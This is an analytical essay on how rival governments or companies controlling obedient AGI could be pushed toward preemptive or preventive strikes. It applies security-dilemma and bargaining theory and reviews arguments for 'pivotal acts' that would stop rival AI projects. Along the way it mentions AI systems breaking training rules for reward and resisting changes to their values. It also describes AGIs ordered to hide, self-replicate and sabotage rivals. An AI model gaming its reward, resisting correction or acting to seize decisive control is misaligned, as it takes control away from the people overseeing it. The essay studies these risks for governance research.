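# First-strike pressures among rival controllers of obedient AI

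## Obedient AI, postponed moral questions and the security dilemma

First-strike pressure among the controllers of powerful AI is a problem for both AI governance and international relations theory. In the clearest case, two governments each have artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks. Each system obeys its government and has no plans of its own. Each government would be content to use its AI for medicine, industry and the protection of its own networks, but neither can see the other's orders. An official could type an instruction to find and disable the rival's data centres in a minute, and the rival might not learn of it until the machines stopped. Each government therefore has to consider what the other will order, what the other expects it to order, and whether it would be wiser to give the instruction first.

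The example is hypothetical, but the rivalry behind it is real. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a commission advising the United States Congress on China recommended in 2024 that the government fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. They add that China does not yet appear bent on such a race. The rivals could also be companies, so "controller" here means the person, company or government whose instructions an obedient AI follows.

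Assuming that AI will be obedient is generous, since nobody has shown how to guarantee it. Rendall and colleagues point to current systems that knowingly break the rules meant to constrain them when doing so earns reward in training. The assumption is still worth making because it isolates a danger that would remain even if engineers could guarantee obedience.

### Obedience and good values

The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls this kind of obedience intent alignment. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he said that an AI is intent-aligned when it is trying to do what you want it to do. An AI that buys apples because it wrongly believes its controller prefers them to oranges is still intent-aligned, because its motive is sound and only its knowledge is at fault. An intent-aligned AI may also misunderstand an order, miss a harmful side effect, or even build a disobedient successor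 by mistake. The definition applies whatever the controller wants, so if she wants a neighbouring country's power grid destroyed, an intent-aligned AI tries to destroy it.

Building AI that acts on the right values, whoever gives the orders, is a different project, usually called value alignment. An AI with good values would presumably refuse an order to torture animals for amusement, while a perfectly obedient one would carry it out. No AI can be both perfectly obedient and fully value-aligned unless its controller never wants anything wrong. There are intermediate targets. An AI might do what its controller would want if she were better informed, or what is good for her whether she wants it or not. Each step away from obedience leaves more of the judgement to the AI. What the controller wants can also be unclear, particularly when the controller is a government, which may want several incompatible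 things at once.

Many people nonetheless want obedience first, mainly because value alignment depends on moral questions that nobody has answered. One is whether there are moral truths that a sufficiently able mind could discover, or only the preferences that people happen to hold. If there are only preferences, builders must also decide whose count and how to weigh them against each other. Builders who put the wrong answer into a very powerful AI might get no chance to revise it, because a system that pursues certain values has a reason to resist changes to them. Obedient AI requires none of these answers in advance. Its controller can tell it to stop, ask it to explain itself, order a correction, and give it a standing instruction to check what she meant before it does anything drastic. So the builders can be somewhat wrong at first and still improve matters as they go, perhaps with the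 AI's help, which might later serve moral inquiry too.

Self-interest also favors obedient AI. Those who pay for powerful AI would mostly rather have it serve their own wishes than an average of humanity's, and Rendall and colleagues expect the same of national leaders. According to the online essay *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, AI developers already aim mainly for instruction-following in practice, and will probably continue to do so until the first AGI. Its author has become less confident that this is easy to achieve.

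Postponing moral questions also carries risks, however. An obedient AI would not resist a bad order, much like a police force that puts the leader's wishes above the law. If engineers learn how to make AI obey, the danger from disobedient AI largely passes, but the danger from obedient AI lasts as long as the AI does, because controllers change their minds and successors replace them. Controllers would also have a motive to prolong this supposedly temporary stage, since moving to an arrangement that answered to more people would mean giving up power. Human values may also be more fragile than the plan assumes. An AI trying to help could, at its controller's own request, produce mistaken but extremely persuasive moral arguments, and so accidentally settle the questions that everyone had agreed to postpone.

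This means that the moral questions stay open only if controllers don't use their AI to do things that can't be undone. It doesn't refute the case for obedience first, which rests on a comparison with trying to get morality right at the first attempt.

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill describe the purpose of such a delay as a long reflection, a period of safety in which humanity works out its values through unhurried argument before it takes irreversible steps. In Ord's account, humanity first secures itself against catastrophe, then reflects, and only then sets about realising whatever future it has judged best. MacAskill particularly stresses avoiding lock-in, where some values or rulers can no longer be displaced. During the reflection, people would go on living, trading and governing themselves much as before, but they would give up the freedom to close off large parts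 of the future based on their present convictions. How long they would need is a separate and difficult question.

Obedient AI allows something like this, because its controllers can leave the deepest questions undecided for a while, during what may be called the holding period. But Ord's sequence puts safety before reflection, and the two governments in the example are not safe. They enter the holding period armed and afraid of each other.

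### Why fear persists between peaceful rivals

John Herz named this predicament in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950), in the first years of the atomic bomb, though he thought it as old as human society. Where groups live side by side with no authority above them, each has to worry that another will attack or subdue it, so it gathers power. This makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst and gather power too, which renews the first group's alarm. This can happen even if none of them is greedy. The Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* (2022) explains that even routine precautions, such as new alliances or military alerts, can start the process. Herz wrote of individuals and groups as well as states, so the argument can extend to companies, although companies in the same country, unlike governments, have courts above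 them.

The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, developed the idea into an account of when the dilemma is severe and when it is mild. He observes that a person can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but states can seldom protect themselves without threatening others. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid any coast and cut off any colony, so foreign governments had to take it into account whatever Britain intended.

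Jervis uses Rousseau's stag hunt to show how well-meaning parties fail to cooperate. A group of hunters can trap a stag if all of them keep their posts, and every hunter prefers a share of stag to a rabbit. But a hunter who suspects that someone else will chase a rabbit does better to chase one himself, and if he voices the suspicion, he makes the others more likely to do the same. Jervis thinks the strongest influence on the dilemma is how much a state would lose if it trusted another and was betrayed. A state that could survive betrayal can wait and see, but one that a surprise attack could destroy has to act on the first ambiguous sign. He cites the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, in which opponents of a crash programme thought the United States was secure enough to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought catastrophe was all but certain if the Soviets got there first. Arguments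 about who must reach AGI first follow much the same pattern.

Two variables then largely determine how severe the security dilemma is. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's forces and take its territory than to protect one's own. Jervis divides this into two questions. The first is how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces, which governs arms races. The second is whether, with the forces already in hand, it is better to strike first or to absorb the first blow, which governs whether a crisis turns into a war.

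The other variable is whether observers can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Jervis's best example of a recognizably defensive preparation was nuclear missiles on submarines. The submarines were hard to find, which gave their owner a second-strike capability, meaning the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Their missiles were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, so they were poorly suited to disarming an enemy, and they did not threaten the other side's submarines. Land-based missiles could be used for either retaliation or a disarming strike, so a rival who counted them learned little about their purpose.

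Put together, the variables yield four worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive preparations look alike** | "Doubly dangerous": peaceful states behave like aggressors. Europe before 1914 came close. | The dilemma persists in a weaker form, and peaceful states can often find compatible policies. Most of history comes closest to this. |
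| **Observers can tell them apart** | There may be no dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states get some warning. | "Doubly stable": Europe before 1914, had its leaders understood the weapons they owned. |

Pre-war Europe appears in two cells because its leaders misjudged whether attack or defense had the advantage. They expected quick victories for whoever attacked, but trenches and machine guns favored the defender. Jervis remarks that had they known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. He also thinks the 1950s would have been more dangerous if leaders had understood how much their vulnerable forces favored striking first. In both periods, leaders' beliefs about the balance put more pressure on them than the actual balance did.

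On the table's second variable, the outlook for obedient AI is poor. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI the way one counts planes or missiles, and that assessments of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Obedience seems to make this worse. A missile submarine cannot become a submarine hunter overnight, but an AI that finds and repairs flaws in its own country's software needs only a different order to exploit the same kinds of flaw in another country's. Even a rival who could inspect the AI thoroughly would have to guess at the intentions of its controller and the controller's successors.

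The first variable is in dispute. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could locate an adversary's submarines and mobile launchers, leaving it unable to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon, whose view Rendall and colleagues report, argues that countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if a superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) directed them. A shift towards attack also may not always do harm. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) finds in a formal model that the welfare of states falls as attack gains the advantage and then partly recovers, though a strong defence remains the best case. Obedient AI therefore seems to belong in the top row of the table, but which column it belongs in is still uncertain. If 1914 is a guide, leaders who believe they are in the left-hand column may act on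 that belief even if it is wrong.

### Two kinds of first strike

A government caught in the dilemma may attack first because it believes the other side is about to strike (a preemptive attack) or because it expects the other side to be stronger later and prefers to fight now (a preventive attack).

The summer of 1914 shows the preemptive motive. According to Jervis, both sides believed that whichever army moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation and gain an irreversible advantage. Each knew that the other believed this, so each had reason both to fear a surprise attack and to launch one. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, by contrast, was preventive. No Iraqi attack was imminent and the reactor was not yet operating, but Israel acted on a prediction of what Iraq might do with it years later.

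The distinction matters for AI because the two motives require different evidence. A preemptive attacker needs some sign of an imminent attack, such as an intrusion into its networks, whereas a preventive attacker needs only a worrying trend, and a rival's new data centre may be enough. AI could make that trend much steeper, because systems that help to design better systems might set off what researchers call an intelligence explosion, in which a modest lead becomes enormous before the side that is behind can respond.

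Promises do not easily remove the preventive motive. The side that will be stronger later may sincerely promise not to exploit its strength, but, as Jervis says of states in general, leaders cannot bind themselves and their successors to the same path. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Rendall and colleagues allow that AGI might one day help countries make binding commitments. The technology that causes the fear would then also provide the remedy, but perhaps too late for leaders who must decide during the transition. Bismarck called preventive war "committing suicide from fear of death", but he also said that no government that thought war inevitable would be so foolish as to let the enemy choose the moment.

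The trailing side's greatest fear is that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought this term into the discussion of AI to describe a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals if it chooses. Even if the holder chose not to, its rivals would depend on its restraint for their independence, and international relations could pass "from anarchy to hierarchy", as Rendall and colleagues put it.

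A pivotal act is a single large action, taken with powerful AI, that stops others from building dangerous AI. Proponents hope to do this with only limited AI capabilities and make the world safer from there. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* distinguishes this approach from solving the alignment problem more fully.

A controller may see a pivotal act as protecting humanity's future, even if everyone else sees it as the attack they had been dreading. Whether a controller should ever attempt one, or strike first at all, depends largely on three questions. The first is whether striking first would be decisive or would leave the other side with enough power to resist and retaliate. The second is whether fear makes leaders strike or more often makes them careful. The third, which concerns the purpose of the holding period, is whether either striking or holding back would settle moral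 questions before anyone has finished thinking about them. A controller who disables every rival to keep those questions open has already decided, alone, who will be able to answer them, but one who holds back may leave that decision to a rival with fewer scruples.

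## How fear of attack becomes a reason to attack

Neither government in the example of the two AGIs wants a war, so it isn't obvious why either would start one. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a paper for the American think tank RAND, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational enemies, each only slightly tempted to strike, could end up at war by worrying about each other's worries. Schelling (1980) opens the version in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. The burglar would like to leave, and the householder would like to let him. But each man may think that the other is about to shoot, or that the other expects to be shot, so either may fire in self-defence at someone who only wanted to defend himself.

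The burglar's problem is preemption. The preventive motive can lead to war even when nobody misunderstands anybody, and it needs a separate example.

### Striking before the rival does

Suppose each government must decide tonight, without seeing the other's choice, whether to order its AI to disable the other's data centres. The table shows what each combination of choices is worth to one government. The numbers are invented and are the same for its rival.

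| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Government waits** | 10 | 0 |
| **Government strikes** | 7 | 3 |

A successful surprise attack is worth 7 rather than 10 because even the winner suffers damage, loses trade and makes new enemies. If both sides strike, each disrupts part of the other's attack and keeps 3.

Let p be the government's estimate of the probability that the rival will wait. Waiting is then worth 10p, because it yields nothing if the rival strikes. Striking is worth 7p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + 4p. Waiting is better only when 10p is more than 3 + 4p, which happens when p is above one half. A government that is 60% sure its rival will wait expects 6 from waiting and 5.4 from striking, so it waits. At 40%, the figures are 4 and 4.6, so it strikes. Schelling used different numbers, but they give the same threshold of 50%.

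This is the stag hunt that Jervis took from Rousseau. Each side wants to do what the other does, so mutual waiting and mutual striking are both stable, meaning neither side gains by changing its choice alone.

The payoff for striking a rival that waits might be 12 instead of 7, perhaps because the winner would gain lasting control over its rival. Striking would then earn more than waiting, which earns 10. Against a rival that strikes, striking earns 3 and waiting earns 0. Striking is therefore best whatever the other side does, even if each government trusts the other to wait. Both governments strike and get 3 each, although both would have got 10 if they had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after two suspects who each do better by informing on the other.

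*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) illustrates this problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. People often escape a prisoner's dilemma when they expect to meet again, because each can punish the other's betrayal next time, but a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate.

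Reassurance can therefore keep the peace in the stag hunt, but keeping it in the prisoner's dilemma requires changing the payoffs. Fearon shows that no peaceful settlement can hold if the difference between a side's chance of winning when it strikes first and its chance when the enemy does is greater than the two sides' combined losses from fighting, measured as a share of what is at stake. At least one side will then always do better by attacking. For example, if a government would win 80% of the time by striking first and 30% of the time if its enemy did, peace requires the combined losses to be at least half the value of what is at stake.

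He doubts that leaders often face such an extreme case. Leaders did not reason this way even in July 1914, and they had already lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks first-strike advantages more likely narrow the range of workable settlements, which makes other disputes more dangerous. An offensive technology can even discourage war if it makes both total victory and total defeat more likely without improving the attacker's odds, because governments that care most about survival will not want to take that risk.

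### When suspicion feeds on itself

Schelling found that fear between fully rational enemies does not build up the way his burglar story suggests. Suppose everyone knows that each government has a 20% chance of attacking through error or malice. Each is then 80% sure that the other won't attack, well above the threshold for waiting, so both wait. Each can also see that the other has reached the same conclusion, so further rounds of "he thinks that I think" add nothing. If the chance were 60%, each would attack at once, and further rounds would again make no difference. The probability of war therefore either stays at the level set by the original risks or jumps to certainty.

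Fearon is sceptical of the stag hunt for a similar reason. If two governments both prefer peace and fear only a failure to coordinate, they should be able to solve the problem by talking.

Suspicion can still grow once governments have to act on poor information. In a second model, Schelling gives each side a warning system that can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane. A government that becomes more afraid will demand less evidence before it retaliates, so it is less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to respond to a false alarm. Its rival now faces a greater risk of an accidental attack, so it demands less evidence too, which gives the first government more to fear. Each adjustment is sensible on its own, but together they make war more likely.

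Doubt about what the rival wants can have the same effect. In *The Hobbesian Trap*, Baliga and Sjöström (2011) study a stag hunt in which each leader knows his own reluctance to attack but not the other's. To put figures on their model, suppose that a leader gains 1 from a surprise attack and loses 10 if he waits while the other attacks, and that leaders' reluctance is spread evenly between 0 and 9. One leader in nine has a reluctance below 1 and attacks whatever he expects the other to do. A leader between 1 and 2 would wait if he were sure the other would too, but a one-in-nine chance of facing an attacker makes him attack. Now two in nine attack, which leads those between 2 and 3 to attack as well, and so on until everyone does.

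The result changes greatly if some leaders would never attack. If reluctance ranged from 0 to 12, a sixth of leaders would wait even if they were certain of being attacked, and the spiral would stop with only a third attacking.

Talking can also stop the spiral, even though every leader wants the other to wait and an aggressor therefore has as much reason as anyone to claim to be peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström show that fairly tough leaders, who would still rather match the other's choice than start a war, may do best to announce that they are hawks, because this tells them what the other will do. The spiral spreads through these leaders, and once they have identified themselves, anyone who sends a conciliatory message must be either very peaceable or very aggressive. If very aggressive leaders are rare, a peaceable leader can risk trusting the message. When there is little to gain from striking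 first, peace becomes almost certain in this version of the model, although without talk everyone would have attacked.

### Fighting before the balance shifts

Fearon reasons that war destroys lives and wealth, so both sides would be better off agreeing to the division of spoils it would produce than fighting over it. An explanation of war therefore has to show why rational enemies fail to reach a settlement that both would prefer. He argues that neither the absence of a world government nor the security dilemma in its usual form explains this on its own. He finds it more convincing that governments keep secrets about their strength and resolve and have motives to lie about them, and that they sometimes cannot bind themselves to keep a bargain.

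The second reason explains preventive war. Suppose two governments dispute something worth 1 today and 9 over all the years to come. A war today would settle the whole dispute. Each side would have an even chance of victory and, win or lose, would lose 1 from the fighting, so war is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to each. Splitting the full 10 equally in peace would give each side 5, which is better for both.

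But suppose one government's AI programme is falling behind, and its chance of winning a war will drop to 0.1 tomorrow. Its rival could then expect 0.9 × 9 − 1 = 7.1 from a war over the remaining 9, and would accept no less in a settlement. That would leave the declining government at most 9 − 7.1 = 1.9. Even if its rival also gives up all of today's stake, peace is worth only 2.9 to the declining government, so it attacks today, when war is worth 4.

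The rising government loses too, because it also gets 4 from the war instead of the 5 it would have had from the equal split. It would gladly promise today to take only 5 of the future 9 and leave its neighbour 4. But both sides know that tomorrow it could get 7.1 by fighting, or about as much by threatening to fight, so its neighbour can't rely on the promise. This commitment problem arises even though neither side has misjudged the other's strength, and it doesn't require either to be unusually greedy.

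A smaller decline would make peace possible. If the declining side's later chance of winning is q, the most it can get later is 9q + 1, so peace can be worth up to 9q + 2. This exceeds 4 when q is above 2/9, or about 0.22. A stable bargain then exists, because the rising side can make the necessary concessions later and still prefer them to war.

It is less certain that the rising side would make these concessions. In Fearon's own model, the rising side makes all the demands and leaves its neighbour only what a later war would have given it. With the numbers here, peace would then require the neighbour to have about a 0.44 chance of winning that later war. Between 0.22 and 0.44, peace depends on how hard the rising side bargains.

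The declining government attacks even if it never expects an invasion, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. Fearon sees something like this in Germany's fear of Russian growth before 1914. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia could have pressed Austria harder there, and probably would have, whatever its original intentions. Fearon thinks this motive made Germany much more willing to risk a war, though he does not think it caused the war by itself.

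*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) traces both preemption and prevention to large, rapid shifts in power that the parties cannot agree to offset. It also describes a motive for war that requires no such shift: peace may cost too much to guard. In the example, an equal peace is worth 5 to each side and war is worth 4, so if each had to spend more than 1 on deterring the other forever, both might prefer to fight now.

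### What obedient AI could change

Published game models of the AI race include RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, but the two simple examples are enough to show where obedient AI would matter. The size and speed of the shift in power may be most important. Ordinary economic growth would hardly cut a government's chances of winning from 0.5 to 0.1 in one step, but an intelligence explosion might. A slower shift would give the rivals more to bargain with before the balance changed. If 4 of the 10 came due before the drop instead of 1, the declining side could receive all 4 and another 1.6 later, for a total of 5.6, which is better than war.

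The declining side can be the one that is ahead, such as a government that has the only AGI but whose rivals are about to catch up. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge that a war to preserve such a monopoly is more likely than a war to prevent one, though they consider preventive war unlikely overall.

A rising government might avert an attack by giving away some of its strength. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains for this reason. The leader in AI could similarly cap its computing power or share its system. But concessions can also make the recipient strong enough to demand more. Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands in 1939 partly because it did not trust him to stop there. Giving a rival advanced chips would pose the same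 problem, and so would giving it a copy of an obedient AI, because the copy would obey its new controller.

Placing a higher value on the future can also increase the pressure to attack, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that a holding period will protect that future. Suppose the future were worth 99 instead of 9, with everything else unchanged. War today would be worth 49 to the declining side, and a peaceful bargain could be better only if that side's later chance of winning stayed above about 0.47. A leader who thinks the whole future depends on who controls AI might therefore fight over a very small decline. The pressure eases if war would also do more damage to that future, or if the rivals want much the same thing, since two governments that would both leave the moral questions open have less to gain by defeating each other.

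Secrecy affects both kinds of first strike. Fearon recounts that in 1904 Russia refused to compromise with Japan because it was sure it would win a war. The Japanese chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, thought Japan had about an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan could not convince Russia of this, because Russia would not have believed a mere claim, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia prevent it. A government whose AI had found serious flaws in a rival's networks would have the same problem, because proving this would show the rival what to repair.

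Complete secrecy may be hard to keep, though. The think tank IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that American security will probably be too weak to stop China from following technical developments inside American AI projects. Such leaks might start a preventive war by revealing a lead, but they might also reassure a rival that no attack is coming. The online essay *Thomas C. Schelling’s “Strategy of Conflict”* quotes Schelling on the physicist Leo Szilard's suggestion that a country might want to give foreign spies immunity from prosecution, because they may be the only people who can convince its enemy that it is not preparing a surprise attack.

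The losses from an attack could rise or fall. If AI allowed a government to disable data centres without killing anyone, each side might lose 0.5 from war rather than 1, and the declining side would then need a later chance of about 0.33, rather than 0.22, for peace to be worthwhile. In the preemption example, complete success with small losses might turn the 7 into 12. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, doubts that the losses would be small. It argues that neither side could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

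AI might also help the defender. Suppose that backups and dispersed computing let a government keep a payoff of 2 after a surprise attack, and that its ability to retaliate cuts the attacker's payoff from 7 to 4. Each side then needs to be only about 14% sure that the other will wait to prefer waiting itself. Peace might become more valuable too. If medicine and industry built on AI doubled the value of mutual waiting to 20, each side would need to be about 19% sure, even without those defenses. If a successful surprise attack were worth 12, the doubling would turn the prisoner's dilemma back into a stag hunt, with a threshold of about 27%.

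Governments already struggle to be confident about a rival when a new order can redirect its AI, and they would be less confident still if fast attacks left less time to check a warning. Frightened governments might then let machines respond on weaker evidence. But better AI could just as well distinguish Schelling's planes from his seagulls, which would reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. Schelling recommended that a government help its enemy detect an attack, or visibly weaken its own ability to attack by surprise, if that keeps the enemy calm. He compared the rivals to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault, and said that if one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

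Learning more about a rival doesn't always reduce the danger. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models the risk of a technological disaster during a race, rather than the risk of war. In the model, rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but cut corners on safety when they learn that they are close. Powell makes a related point about war. Britain fought in 1939 after becoming more certain about Hitler, because it had learned that it could not accept his demands.

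### Governments that are not single minds

Both examples treat a government as one person who has stable aims and calculates correctly. Schelling himself stresses that real decisions in a crisis can depend on who happens to be in the room. If a cabinet votes, more fear may mean more votes for attack, so the probability of war can rise gradually with the rival's fear even though every member is rational. Rival factions inside a country can also fail to make binding promises to each other, and Powell describes how this can lead to fighting that would not occur if each state acted as one person.

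Obedient AI could make a government act more like the single person in the models. An order to attack would no longer need the cooperation of many officers who might question, delay or leak it, and who might have stopped a frightened leader. The leader might also lose less personally from a war if machines do the fighting and the public suffers the damage. Fearon thinks that leaders who gain from war without bearing its losses are very important in practice, but he leaves them out of his models.

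Fearon also gives a reason to doubt that leaders calculate as the models require. A rational leader who meets unexpected firmness should suspect that the enemy is stronger than he had thought, and lower his estimate of his own chance of winning. Fearon knew of no clear case of a leader reasoning this way in an international crisis, although leaders very often revised their views of the enemy's willingness to fight.

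The examples also assume that the parties can divide what they are fighting over. Emery-Xu and colleagues object that it makes little sense to speak of shares when a new technology might bring a sudden and overwhelming gain in power. Powell offers a possible answer. He shows that two states fighting over something they cannot divide still have agreements that both would prefer to war, and that the difficulty is getting either side to keep them. A government with an overwhelming lead in AI could still share the benefits with its rivals, but they could not hold it to a promise it made before taking the lead.

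## The case for acting first to stop rival projects

Whoever built AGI first would have few or no rivals for a while, and could use that time to stop anyone else from building it. Several writers on AI safety have argued that the first builders ought to do this, or will feel that they have to. These writers imagine a developer who is cautious rather than greedy, expects many more groups to have the same technology within a year or two, and sees no way to be safe from all of them.

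### Yudkowsky's argument

The best-known version of this argument is in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He thinks nobody can avert disaster just by deciding not to build AGI. Suitable chips are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms, so ever weaker groups will be able to build it. He estimates that two years after the leading group gains the ability to destroy the world, five other groups will have it too. Even if all the powerful groups held back together, they would only delay the problem unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide.

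Yudkowsky argues that building a system that is safe because it is weak doesn't help either. A sponge is safe, he notes, but making one does not stop a careless company from destroying the world six months later. He concludes that while only one or a few groups have AGI, they must use it for a "pivotal act" that stops anyone else from building a dangerous one. His usual example is burning all the GPUs, the chips on which companies train AI. He says he does not recommend this, but uses it to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be, so that people can check whether a proposed safety method would still work on an AI that strong.

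He also rejects the idea that a gentler act would be enough. Nobody can solve the problem today because other groups of about equal strength don't want to be stopped. An AI that could overcome their resistance would have to do things its builders could not work out themselves, which makes it dangerous unless they have designed it extremely well. Using AI to improve public debate would be pleasant but would not stop the next project. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* quotes a definition of "pivotal act" that is deliberately narrow, to guard against people who learn that their favourite project matters less than they thought and keep arguing that it could still be relevant somehow.

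Yudkowsky would accept an AGI that performed a pivotal task even if it had just under a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. This sounds monstrous to anyone who doesn't share his belief that everyone will almost certainly die otherwise. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, his colleague Nate Soares responds similarly to the objection that a pivotal act gives a few people too much control over the future. He agrees that a competent worldwide collaboration would be better, but says that without one the job falls to whoever happens to be able to prevent the catastrophe.

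Yudkowsky feared that a rival would build an AGI it could not control. If every developer knew how to make AI obey, his argument would lose its main premise. A rival's AGI might still be a threat, but only because of what the rival might order it to do.

### The same conclusion for obedient AI

Seth Herd, who works on AI alignment, says in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) that engineers can probably make AGI obey, and that he is no longer sure he wants to help them do it. He expects the first AGIs to follow orders, because obedience is probably easier to build than good values and because the people who run AI projects like power.

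Herd also expects progress to be slow enough that the first AGI could not invent a decisive weapon overnight. Its controller would have to hack into rival projects and sabotage them, then monitor the world closely enough to catch new ones, rather than send out tiny robots to melt the world's chips. This might fail or start a nuclear war, and the people in charge might lack the nerve to try. Herd thinks a government would be more likely than a company to try, but that its attempt would carry a greater risk of nuclear escalation.

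If nobody tries to stop rival projects, more and more people will control AGIs that can improve themselves. Eventually one of them tells an AGI to hide, build factories that can copy themselves, and use them to become more intelligent until it finds an attack that will work. The factories could be underground or even far from Earth, so better network security might not help. Herd thinks that whoever first abandons all restraint will probably win. Ruthless controllers may give the order while better people are still hoping for peace, so the winner could easily be among the worst controllers. The result might be extinction or a permanent dictatorship.

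He describes this as a prisoner's dilemma played only once, by a growing number of players. He admits that the nuclear standoff is fairly similar and that the world has survived it so far, but only nine countries take part. A rough calculation shows why the number could matter. Suppose each controller has a 1% chance each year of ordering such an attack, whatever the others do. With three controllers, the chance that at least one gives the order within 20 years is about 45%. With nine it is about 84%, and with thirty it is above 99%. Halving the number of controllers would reduce the risk about as much as halving the yearly chance for each. The risk would be lower than this if additional controllers made an attack easier to detect and punish, and higher if they made everyone more afraid.

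Two of Herd's steps seem to conflict. If the first to attack probably wins, the first builder should be able to win by attacking, so a pivotal act ought to be feasible. But a later attacker may not be able to keep new AGIs from appearing if the first builder can't. The steps are compatible if the first AGI is too weak for a clean victory but its successors a few years later are strong enough. A pivotal act may also succeed and still kill a great many people. The leader then has a reason to wait for a better weapon, but knows that someone else may get one first.

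Herd's essay originally predicted that the first group or groups to control AGI probably wouldn't attempt a pivotal act before fully self-improving AGI could spread. Two days after publishing it and discussing it with readers, he changed his forecast. He now thought the danger was so obvious that they probably would, even if the attempt was risky.

This would be a preventive attack, but it differs from the one Fearon's argument explains. In that argument, the declining government knows which rival it would have to bargain with, even if it can't trust the rival's promises. A government worried about the spread of AGI is mostly afraid of controllers who do not exist yet. It cannot bargain with them, and a treaty among today's AGI holders would not bind them unless someone could enforce it.

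Herd therefore hopes for enforcement by agreement. He thinks a handful of governments with superintelligence could coexist for a time, but not indefinitely unless their AIs found ways of cooperating that nobody has thought of yet. A few controllers with similar goals might carry out a pivotal act together. They would declare a worldwide moratorium on developing and spreading AGI, use the AGI they already had to enforce it with as little force as possible, and share its benefits widely so that other governments would accept the arrangement, "at least on paper". Enforcement might require watching everyone. Herd mentions a proposal to preserve some privacy through encryption, but does not know whether it would work.

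The controllers would then use obedient AI to work out how to build AI with good values, and hand control to that second AI before someone ruthless took power. This would end the holding period. It might also settle the moral questions too soon, but that is a separate problem.

In a later comment on American policy, collected in *Seth Herd's Shortform*, Herd says governments are likely to recognise that AGI matters for national security and to pursue it themselves. He suggests that if the United States did so soon enough, it might work with China to slow the spread of AGI. He finds it less plausible that the United States would do this alone.

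### When a defender could afford to wait

None of this follows if the holders of AGI could simply defend themselves. Eli Tyre examines when they could not in *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, which begins from Yudkowsky's argument. He considers a world in which the most capable AI is never far ahead of the next, and says that a pivotal act is needed if conflict between powerful AIs comes to turn on a weapon or method of attack that meets two conditions:

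- It favours either the attacker or the more intelligent side.
- Someone can develop and deploy it either cheaply or quietly.

The first condition has two alternatives because an attacker's advantage differs from an advantage in intelligence. To explain the latter, Tyre imagines two AIs that command fleets of drones, one 1.5 times as smart as the other, and asks how many more drones the less intelligent AI would need to make the fight even. If it would need only a few more, humans and their obedient AIs could hold off a smarter enemy by having more equipment. If it would need an enormous number, even a slightly smarter enemy would be extremely dangerous.

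A weapon's cost and how easily it can be hidden determine whether a ban could work. Nuclear weapons strongly favour the attacker, and a country has little defence against them except the threat of retaliation. But making them takes scarce uranium and a complicated industrial process, so other countries have been able to keep the number of nuclear powers to about nine. Tyre thinks there would be very little hope of preventing nuclear explosions if anyone could cause one with some metal, glass and an electric current. A ban on expensive and conspicuous AI weapons might hold for a while, but governments would have to predict what the next generation of AI could invent and ban that too. Tyre argues that if humanity were good at this, it could simply ban AGI.

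If either condition fails, Tyre thinks a pivotal act looks less necessary. Many reasonably well-behaved AIs could then build defences that would defeat even the most powerful system, as long as that system was not too far ahead and the AIs did not conspire with each other. They might jointly punish any AI that broke a rule against mass destruction, so each would do better to support the rule than to challenge it.

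Tyre nonetheless expects both conditions to hold, because the attacker chooses where to fight. An attacker needs only one method that works, so a defender has to be safe against all of them, including ones nobody has discovered. He calls this adverse selection. If there are 20 independent methods and the defence against each is 95% likely to hold, the chance that at least one defence fails is 64%. Similarly, if intelligence is decisive in only one field, the smarter side can compete there and use its winnings to gain an advantage in the others. It might do this without a sudden attack, for example by making money on the stock market for years until it also had more resources than its enemies.

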